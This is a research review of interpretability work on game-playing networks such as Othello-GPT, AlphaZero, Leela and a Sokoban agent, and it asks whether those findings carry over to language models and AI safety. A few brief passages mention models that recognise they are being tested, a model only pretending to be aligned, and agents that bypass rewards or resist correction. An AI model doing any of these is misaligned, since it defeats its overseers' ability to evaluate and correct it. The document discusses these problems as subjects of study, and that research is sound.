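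It also made editing simpler. To turn a square from "theirs" into "mine", a researcher adds a multiple of the probe's "mine" weights to the activations. After C5, White can legally play C4, C6 or E6. If the researcher changes E5 to "mine", White has discs on both E4 and E5, so the network should stop predicting E6 and start predicting B5 and C3. In such tests by Nanda and colleagues, the network made an average of 0.10 errors after the edit, compared with 2.72 without it. When they erased a disc instead, the average was 0.02.

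Other researchers have found the same kind of coding in other Othello networks. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found it in networks of various depths, although editing the network's internal representation of the board affected its predictions only in certain layers. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

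### A board built from local rules

Othello-GPT can't work out the board in a long game by replaying it one move at a time, as a person could, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model instead uses many separate rules that each apply to a small part of the board.

One rule concerns A4, on the top edge. If a player has just moved there and the two squares below, B4 and C4, are occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This shift is reasonable because a disc on A4 often captures the discs below it. It is wrong if B4 or C4 still belongs to the player about to move, in which case later layers correct it.

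The network also has neurons, its individual calculating units, that respond to patterns that make a move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns. For 75% of them, Lin and colleagues found a neuron that detected the pattern almost perfectly, looking only at three layers and at neurons tied to a single move. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has gone, which helps because corner squares are rarely playable early on. Their best guess was that the network uses a collection of independent rules of thumb, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a single compact method.

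Some readers of Lin and colleagues' post doubted that there was a real contrast between a set of rules and an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also carries out a long series of local checks. If a network makes all the checks at once, even an exact method will look like a set of unrelated rules. One reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules, in which case they might amount to an algorithm.

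Later research supports the local rules but finds that they are only part of the explanation. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly each neuron responds. The trees predicted the responses of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. When they replaced rule-like neurons with the matching trees, the network still predicted legal moves well, but when they removed those neurons, its accuracy fell sharply.

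They also switched off only the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to under a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific, but the network often predicted the move anyway, so it must have other ways to predict it. Singh and colleagues mention circuits, described by Maar in 2025, that update who owns each disc across many moves and don't follow local rules.

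Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs that the network used more than one method to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares become playable as the board fills up, so the network may need less information to predict legal moves. Yet editing its internal representation of the board still changed its late-game predictions in the expected way.

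The argument over local rules is therefore mostly about how the network calculates the board, and it doesn't undermine the evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a standard from recent philosophy, on which an internal feature represents something only if it helps cause the relevant behaviour and its use explains the system's success. The edits provide much of the evidence needed to meet that standard. Beckmann and Queloz also argue that crude shortcuts and more general mechanisms can coexist in the same model, which is what the Othello experiments seem to have found.

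### Two games in one network

A language model has to handle many sets of rules, such as the grammars of different languages. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied a small version of this problem by training networks on pairs of games that use the same board. In one variant, a player flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, trapped discs disappear. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the labels of the squares.

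The networks predicted both games in a pair almost as well as possible, without keeping a separate internal board for each. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could be used to edit the internal board in a variant nearly as effectively as one trained on the variant itself. With scrambled labels, the representations of the two boards at first looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 (1 means identical). A single rotation of the activations raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random data treated the same way.

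The same list of moves can be legal in two games but produce different boards. Chawla and colleagues found that part of the network's middle layers encodes which game is being played, and that altering the activations there could change which rules the network applied. Handling two games is closer to a language model's situation than handling one, although the researchers wrote both sets of rules and knew exactly where they conflicted.

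### Signs of an illegal move

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, asked whether the network also represents rule violations. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing where no disc would flip, and making a move only the opponent could make. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones, and the three kinds of illegal move from each other.

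Cao and colleagues also built a detector that, unlike these probes, needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, and gives a move a high score if the shifts become unusually small from that move onwards. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many rarely active components, raised this to about 75%.

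That is far too unreliable to use as an alarm. Cao and colleagues also leave it to future research to test whether the shift in activations affects what the network does next.

### Good predictions from a bad map

The most serious challenge to claims about world models came from tests of behaviour. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) began with a simplified Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without keeping any record of the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time. A high rate of legal moves can therefore be almost no evidence that a model tracks the board.

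They proposed two stricter tests:

- **Same state.** If two lists of moves lead to the same position, the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the Connect-4 example, column 1 then column 2 gives the same position as column 2 then column 1.
- **Different states.** If two lists lead to different positions, some continuation will be legal after one and illegal after the other, and the network should tell them apart. The continuation may need to be long.

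Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to both versions of Othello-GPT and to networks trained on directions for Manhattan taxi journeys. The taxi networks produced a legal next turn almost every time, and probes could read the current junction from their activations at least 91% of the time. The last column of the table gives the share of games or journeys that stayed legal when the researchers replaced about 10% of the network's moves or turns with other legal ones.

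| Training data | Same state | Different states | Still legal after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, strong players | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello, random moves | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Taxis, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Taxis, shortest routes with varied traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Taxis, random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

A perfect score on either test is 1. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time, but it failed on most journeys that included a few detours. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the directions produced by the network trained on random routes, and the map contained impossible streets that passed over other streets.

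The original Othello result holds up well under these tests. Most of the probe and editing experiments used the network trained on random moves, which scored close to 1 on both tests. Only the network trained on strong players' games failed. Random play covers many positions that good players avoid, which may force a network to learn the rules more fully. The amount of data could also matter, since the random set was nearly 180 times as large. But the taxi network trained on varied traffic saw over ten times as many journeys as the one trained on plain shortest routes, and it did no better on the same-state test. More data of a similar kind therefore doesn't seem to be enough.

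### From planets' orbits to the force of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a harder test. If a network has learned how its world works, that knowledge should help it learn a related task from a few examples. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

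m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions didn't follow this law. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the predictions, they got a different and meaningless one for each of five groups of solar systems. A simple method that received the masses, positions and velocities directly recovered Newton's law every time.

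In the Othello version, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on 100 examples at a time. A network that relies on the board should give the same position the same label, whatever moves led to it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, almost the same as a transformer with no Othello training. It was also worse than that transformer at giving different boards different labels.

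Vafa and colleagues suggest that these networks recover only enough of the board to find the legal moves. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the board it produced still had the same legal moves as the real one.

This result may not apply directly to Othello-GPT, for two reasons. The networks in this study chose a legal move only about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Li and colleagues' network. Nanda and colleagues' probes were also right about nearly every square, including squares with no effect on the next move. A network could well contain an accurate board and still not use it to learn a new task from 100 examples. The edits show that Othello-GPT uses the board for its original task, while the 2025 study tested networks on other tasks.

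Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. Chawla and colleagues use the term for any internal representation from which one could reconstruct the state of the game. The 2024 tests require the network to allow exactly the right continuations, and the 2025 test requires it to rely on the state when learning new tasks. Othello-GPT meets the first definition and comes very close to the second, but nobody has shown that it meets the third.

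### What would a claim about language models need?

These results don't automatically transfer to a chatbot, because each depends on something the researchers knew about the game. Suppose someone claims that the email assistant from the start of this report has an internal record of which bills its user has paid. For each Othello result, the table lists what the equivalent evidence would be.

| Result in Othello | Evidence needed for the email assistant |
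|---|---|
| A probe reads the board | Bank records to check the probe against, and emails in which the wording doesn't give the answer away |
| Edits change the predicted moves | A list, made in advance, of which replies should change after an edit and which should stay the same |
| The board is coded as "mine" and "theirs" | Tests of several possible codings, such as "paid" or "needs action", before anyone concludes that the record is missing |
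| Neurons follow local rules | Rules that predict the neurons' responses to new emails, and proof that removing those neurons harms only the relevant behaviour |
| Two games share one board | Two real systems, such as two companies' billing rules, with known similarities and conflicts |
| Illegal moves leave a trace | An agreed definition of a mistake, and a rate of false alarms low enough to be useful |
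| Different lists of moves lead to one state | Pairs of email threads that differ in wording but leave exactly the same bills unpaid |
| Networks fail to use the state in new tasks | New tasks that depend on which bills are paid, tried on a model that already handles the bills well |

Vafa and colleagues tried the same-state test on language models in 2024, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, and it scored only 0.21. Models have improved much since then, so the score is out of date. The experiment shows that researchers can run this test using only a chatbot's answers, if they can list every possible state.

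Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that researchers studying language models should first ask whether a model has learned how language works, and then whether this gives it a model of the world that language describes. In Othello, the two questions are almost the same, because the moves are both the network's entire language and the events that change the board.

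Emails don't determine the facts in this way. If a user writes "I'll pay on Friday", that message doesn't show whether they paid, so the best internal record would be a probability that the bill is paid. Cao and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers learned to represent such probabilities for small artificial processes with hidden states. The experimenters could check the probabilities because they had written the processes.

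## Do interpretability results from board games carry over to language models?

Othello-GPT only had to predict legal moves. A network that plays to win also has to judge positions and prepare for later moves, so researchers can use such a network to study whether networks use ideas that people would recognise and whether they plan. Both questions matter for language models too. Chess suits both because players have been naming its ideas for centuries and strong programs can check most lines of play.

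### Human ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero was trained without human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used linear probes to test whether its network had still learned human ideas. They reasoned that if it had, other networks probably would too.

They defined a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. Some of their concepts are simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as the safety of the king, came from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess program. They took positions from 100,000 human games and trained a separate probe for each concept, at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. For concepts with a range of values, they scored the probe by

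r² = 1 − Σ(true value − predicted value)² ÷ Σ(true value − average value)²

A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if it always predicts the average. For Stockfish's overall assessment of a position, the score passed 0.75 after ten layers, once the network had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate.

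Some of the probes' errors reflected a real difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. In 12 extreme cases, the probe rated White's position far more highly than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search plays them out. McGrath and colleagues did not, however, test whether AlphaZero uses the information that the probes found.

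### Lessons for grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked instead for ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked. Nobody could train a probe for these, since nobody had labelled examples. The researchers used AlphaZero's own search:

1. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that scored higher at every step of the preferred line.
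2. They used positions that illustrated this direction to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They discarded concepts that activations from human games could account for as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

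| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each percentage comes from only 12 or 16 puzzles. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. There was no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the gain. The players' comments are also evidence of learning. One player called one of AlphaZero's plans "not natural" after seeing it. He or she had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the earlier puzzles on that concept, but later found two in four new ones.

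### Does a chess network look ahead?

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. It normally combines a neural network with a search, but the network plays well on its own, choosing each move in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether the network chooses moves by recognising patterns in the current position or by working out later moves.

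In one puzzle the researchers used, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4 to choose the knight move. Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, which makes this easy to test. The researchers changed a small detail of the position, ran the network again, and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original one. If the network then gave the right move a lower probability, the original activations for that square had held information it needed.

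Across about 22,500 puzzles, replacing the activations in a later layer for the square where the player's next move would land lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the most important of the other squares had an average effect of 0.55, which would reduce 50% only to 37%. A probe identified the landing square of the player's next move 92% of the time, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

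Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also studied one line of play at a time. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that Leela considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

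Finding look-ahead in a network is not enough to predict what it will play. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move each layer of Leela's network favoured, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers had shifted towards cautious play. When the researchers adjusted the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

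Sandmann and colleagues point to earlier research that found a similar effect in language models. When prompts included examples with false answers, the models' later layers overrode correct answers that researchers could read from the middle layers. This effect is one of the closer parallels between the two kinds of network, and it means that a wrong answer doesn't prove a model can't find the right one.

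### From pushing boxes to writing rhymes

Leela's network learns from the results of a search, which may encourage it to look ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from rewards alone, with no search and no built-in model of the game. They used probes to read from the network whether the agent would later step onto each square or push a box off it, and in which direction. When drawn as arrows on the board, these readings often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the agent had extra time before its first move.

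The researchers then changed the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and adjusted the activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never use. Adjusting the final layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for adjustments in random directions.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) identified many of the weights that extend a route from one square to the next. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but the researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by making these weights 1.4 times as strong. Their findings from small boards were therefore useful on a much larger one, although the rules were the same.

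In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which gave evidence of planning in a language model. They used circuit tracing, which breaks a model's activations into components that people can label and follows how each affects the others. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added a line ending in "rabbit". Components for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. The new line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed those components, and in "green" when they activated a component for "green" instead.

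The evidence that a language model plans rhymes has the same form as the evidence for planning in chess and Sokoban networks. In each case, researchers found a representation of a future step, changed it, and saw the behaviour change. This doesn't show that the mechanism is the same. The mechanism in Leela, the chess network, depends on activations tied to the squares of a board, which text doesn't have. Rhyming is also one of the more game-like things a language model does, because few words fit and the ending is easy to check. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

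### Scoring a tool against the board

Comparing findings is one way to look for transfer. A more direct way is to test the same tool on games and on language. Researchers have done this with the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which also helped to detect illegal moves in Othello. If x is the list of activations, an SAE approximates it by adding up a few components:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each component has a fixed direction, d, and an activity level, f, and b is a constant. Training reduces the sum of the approximation error and a penalty on the f's, so that most of them are zero for any input. Researchers hope each component will then have one readable meaning. For ordinary text, they have no list of the meanings a good SAE should find.

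Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, got around this by training SAEs on Othello-GPT and on a similar network that predicts the moves of chess games. For chess, they could list 768 facts about where pieces stand, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. They used two measures:

- **Coverage.** For each fact, find the single component that detects it best, and average the results over all the facts.
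- **Board reconstruction.** Use only components that are right at least 95% of the time when they are active, and see how much of each board they recover together.

Both use the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the component is right when it is active) with recall (how many of the true cases it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 of 1,000 positions, and three components respond to it:

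| Component | Positions where active | Of these, knight on f3 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | **0.67** |
| B | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| C | 50 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

For coverage, the knight scores 0.67, because A is the best single detector. Reconstruction excludes A, whose precision is too low. But if B and C are active in different positions, they catch the knight 88 times out of 100 with only two false alarms. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the board well even when no single component stands for "knight on f3". (The actual reconstruction score is an F1 for all the pieces on a board, averaged over many boards.)

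These were the best scores among more than 500 SAEs for each game:

| | Linear probe | SAE on the trained network | SAE on an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The SAEs found some of what the networks had learned. The two measures also detected improvements that the standard ones missed. For example, SAEs with 8,192 components did better than SAEs with 4,096, although the standard measures rated them equally. But SAEs fell well short of linear probes, and Karvonen and colleagues concluded that the SAEs were not capturing everything the networks encoded.

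### The same tool on language

Karvonen and colleagues did not test whether SAEs were useful for anything beyond describing a network. In 2025, several groups tested this on language models. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which needed little compute and worked very well. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

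*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion across many classification tasks. On average, classifiers built on SAE components did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every condition tested. SAEs seemed useful for spotting mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but simpler methods achieved similar results. The paper also notes that earlier successes, such as removing bias from a classifier, had each examined a single example, and that some had used weak comparisons. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising results misled them several times, with the advantage disappearing once they found a stronger method to compare against.

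Linear probes beat SAEs at detecting things that researchers had already named, both in board games and in language models. The 2024 board-game scores could have served as a warning, but they didn't prove that the same would happen in language models, because a tool can miss many chess pieces and still find whatever matters in a harmful request.

The comparison also favours probes. To train a probe, researchers need labelled examples of what they are looking for. An SAE needs no labels, so it might reveal something nobody had thought to label. Beckmann and Queloz describe a component in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model's output identified the model as the bridge. Researchers found the planned rhyme using circuit tracing, which relies on a close relative of the SAE.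 Both results concern uses that a comparison with probes doesn't measure, though neither shows that SAEs are the best tool for a practical task.

### What known answers make possible

When the best SAE scored 0.48 for coverage in chess, Karvonen and colleagues knew that it had failed to separate facts that were in the network, because probes had found them there. But researchers have no list of what a chatbot represents, so if an SAE trained on one has no component for sarcasm, they can't tell whether the SAE missed it, the chatbot doesn't represent it, or it is spread over several components that nobody has recognised.

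Artificial data can also provide such a list. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built data from components they had chosen and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Nobody could calculate that figure for a real language model. Known answers also let researchers keep trying new linear probes on Othello-GPT until one matched the board.

The drawback is that such tests favour questions with clear answers. In chess, researchers can list in advance all 768 possible facts about which piece is on which square, such as whether a white knight is on f3, and each is true or false after every move. Honesty doesn't break down into a list like this. A salesman who says that most customers are satisfied, when 51% are, has told the truth but may still have misled the buyer. People will disagree about whether he was dishonest, and it makes little sense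 to ask whether each word of his reply was honest. Intent is also hard to label, since a novelist and a poisoner might type the same question.

Chess has a mild version of this problem. Stockfish's "threats" score combines the threats on the board with a judgement of how serious they are. McGrath and colleagues' probes predicted this score rather poorly, and the researchers couldn't be sure why. The network might have spread the information over too many activations for the probes to use, or it might have weighted the threats differently from Stockfish. The researchers could check more specific questions, such as whether a player could capture the queen, and the probes predicted those answers well. A researcher studying honesty can also ask narrower questions, such as whether a model contradicts something it stated earlier, but people may not agree that the answers together measure honesty.

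Probes can still detect vague concepts. The DeepMind probes detected harmful intent well, and probes trained to separate honest from dishonest answers also worked in *Among Us*. In both cases, somebody had first supplied labels. Board games give researchers practice at finding a concept once they have labels, but almost none at deciding what the labels should be. Games don't always require researchers to name a concept in advance. Schut and colleagues tested unnamed ideas by checking whether a student played better after learning them. That test still depended on AlphaZero to provide the right move, and no equivalent authority exists on honest advice.

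### How simple should a model system be?

Supporters of studying small networks can point to ordinary programming. Someone who understands how a sorting program handles five items can predict how it will handle five million, because the steps are the same. The Sokoban network's success on the larger board fits this argument. Critics reply that a large language model may use different steps from a small network, so a method that explains the small one may reveal little about the large one.

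In December 2025, Neel Nanda and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a different standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and recommended starting from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, trying the simplest method first, and measuring progress on tasks with checkable results. In one of their examples, Anthropic's researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to make it less likely to recognise that it was being tested, then looked for changes in its behaviour. The experiment was useful even without a full explanation of how the model recognises a test.

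By this standard, a high score on chess boards is worth pursuing only if it predicts success at something people need. In the SAE results, a board-game ranking agreed with a later ranking on language tasks, but one case is not enough to show that such scores are generally a good guide.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that understanding a mechanism is most valuable when behaviour alone can't distinguish between explanations, for instance when a model might only be pretending to be aligned. His group had recently trained small language models in which most weights are zero, and traced how they carry out simple tasks such as choosing the right mark to close a quotation in computer code. Although these are language models, the tasks have exact answers, much like working out the state of an Othello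 board.

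## Is there evidence that games biased which safety problems get attention?

Chess positions are easier to label than honest answers, which gives researchers a reason to study chess positions. It doesn't follow that the field as a whole has neglected honesty. To show that games biased safety research, somebody would have to show that researchers would have chosen other problems without them. Three kinds of evidence would help:

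- **The share of safety papers that use games, year by year.** This would show how heavily researchers relied on games, and when that changed.
- **Problems that rose or fell with the environments for studying them.** Suppose papers on side effects went from 5 a year to 20 after DeepMind released its gridworlds in 2017, while papers on oversight, which the grids left out, went from 5 to 15. The grids would then explain about 5 of the 15 extra papers on side effects, because the other 10 match the growth elsewhere.
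- **A comparison with communities that never used games.** If they overlooked the same problems, games are probably not the reason.

The reviews and histories below contain no such count of games or before-and-after figures for any game environment, but they are enough to test parts of the idea.

### What the reviews counted

For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases in November 2023 for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, summary or keywords. They found 2,666, added 117 by following citations from influential papers, and kept 383 after reading them. The most common concern in these papers was noisy or unusual data, and the least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes agents that bypass their reward signal or resist correction.

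Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by method. The second-largest group was agent simulations, which mostly drew on reinforcement learning. The size of this group is the closest figure to a count of games, but the group covers simulated robot arms as well as gridworlds, so the share of simulations that were games is unknown. They add that most of the reinforcement learning studies tested their methods in simulated environments and favoured mathematically well-defined problems.

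The review's list of risks builds on one from DeepMind. A review like this can show which recognised risks get the most attention, but it is likely to miss any problem not on its list. This one also leaves out most of the online forums and unreviewed papers where much alignment research appears.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, categorized 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Comparing their categories with the 2017 gridworlds, from which Leike and colleagues left out oversight, interpretability and problems with several agents, gives a rough test of whether researchers favor safety problems that have test environments.

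| Problem | In the 2017 gridworlds? | Share of company papers, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback, including oversight | No | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | No | 24% |
| Robustness | Yes | 13% |
| Side effects | Yes | No category of its own |
| Safe interruption | Yes | No category of its own |
| Safety with several AI systems | No | 0% |

Two of the three omitted problems became the most popular, while side effects did not get a category, even though researchers had built several games for studying them. If ready-made environments decided what people studied, the omitted problems should have received little attention.

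The test has weaknesses. Researchers had used Atari games to study human feedback, so that problem also had ties to games. The map also begins in 2022, when language models were already taking over, so it misses the years when the grids would have had most influence. The interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy, commenting on Stein-Perlman's post about the map, *IAPS* (2024), checked the area he knew and assumed all the data were fairly noisy. Another reader didn't think counting papers was a good strategy.

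The absence of papers on multi-agent safety looks like better evidence of bias, but games are an odd explanation for it, since poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy all have several players. Delaney and colleagues note that DeepMind did publish general research on interacting agents, such as a paper on Melting Pot, a collection of small multiplayer games. DeepMind therefore had suitable games but published nothing that Delaney and colleagues counted as multi-agent safety.

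### What went wrong in real accidents

Counting papers can't reveal a problem nobody wrote about. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) instead took three of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", found real failures that seemed to fit each one, and asked what had gone wrong.

For safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal car crashes. In one, in March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as she crossed the road, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Raji and Dobbe point out that this resembles the absent supervisor gridworld. But Uber's managers could have checked on their drivers afterwards and rarely did, and federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". The gridworld's supervisor is either present or absent, and there are no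 managers who have to make sure the supervisor does the job.

In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a white truck that its software had not distinguished from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any time, so the car was interruptible in the theorists' sense. But he did not take over, and investigators named over-reliance on the automation as one of the causes. The off-switch grid can't reproduce this failure, because whether the agent is interrupted is random and nobody has to notice a danger.

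Their example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest for which the company released its customers' film ratings. Customers sued over their privacy. Research on side effects usually starts from a designer who wants to avoid harm but can't list every possible harm. In this case, the company stood to gain from better recommendations while its customers bore the risk.

For oversight, they chose a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from accessing patient records, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised the lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The programme closed before any doctor trusted the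 tool enough to use it on patients.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that the causes lay largely in how organisations and users dealt with the technology, though better perception software would have prevented both crashes. They picked a handful of cases to match the list, so the cases can't show how often failures have such causes. The cases do show that a list of technical problems can leave out important causes, but not that games led to the omission, since "Concrete Problems" explained its list with an office-cleaning robot.

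Specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines, had already described over-reliance on automation by the 1990s. They also use simulators a great deal, but a flight simulator has a pilot in it. The important difference may therefore be that a gridworld doesn't include a person who can get bored or frightened.

### Neighbouring fields

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compares AI safety with fair machine learning, where researchers try to stop automated decisions from treating groups of people unjustly, and with "human-in-the-loop autonomy", where they design robots and vehicles that work around people.

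The fairness researchers were the most willing to engage with social critics, and even to discuss whether some uses of AI, such as facial recognition by police, should exist at all. They work mainly with data about people rather than games, so their willingness is what we would expect if games had narrowed AI safety.

Andrus and colleagues' history of the fields suggests another cause. Fairness research grew partly out of complaints about systems already in use, such as an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that courts used in pretrial detention decisions. AI safety grew out of fears about future systems, which had not yet harmed anyone. Andrus and colleagues trace the formal assumptions they criticise in AI safety, such as perfectly rational agents, to economic theory and not to video games. They also found that researchers in all three fields tended to describe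 social problems in ways that made them technically solvable. Their comparison is qualitative, and they did not set out to study the effect of games.

### Narrowing without games

Sociologists have better evidence that a way of measuring progress can narrow a field. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) interviewed 45 people from across the history of AI and analysed 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018. They describe early AI as well-funded rival camps with no agreed way to settle arguments. The camps demonstrated their programs on "toy problems" such as simplified chess and simulated building blocks.

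Much of the funding disappeared in the 1980s. An official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, then proposed a contest that would award the grant to the program with the highest accuracy on unseen data. In 1987 a statistical speech-recognition program narrowly beat one based on hand-written rules, and the following year it won easily. Such contests spread, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the features that became standard: something to predict, data split into training and test sets, a measure of success, and a public leaderboard.

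Koch and Peterson argue that accuracy gradually displaced other values. For example, machine learning papers often used to include a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that needed little data. Tables of final scores largely replaced these graphs. After a neural network won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin, deep learning papers multiplied. The amount of research on rival methods stayed roughly level, so its share of a fast-growing field shrank.

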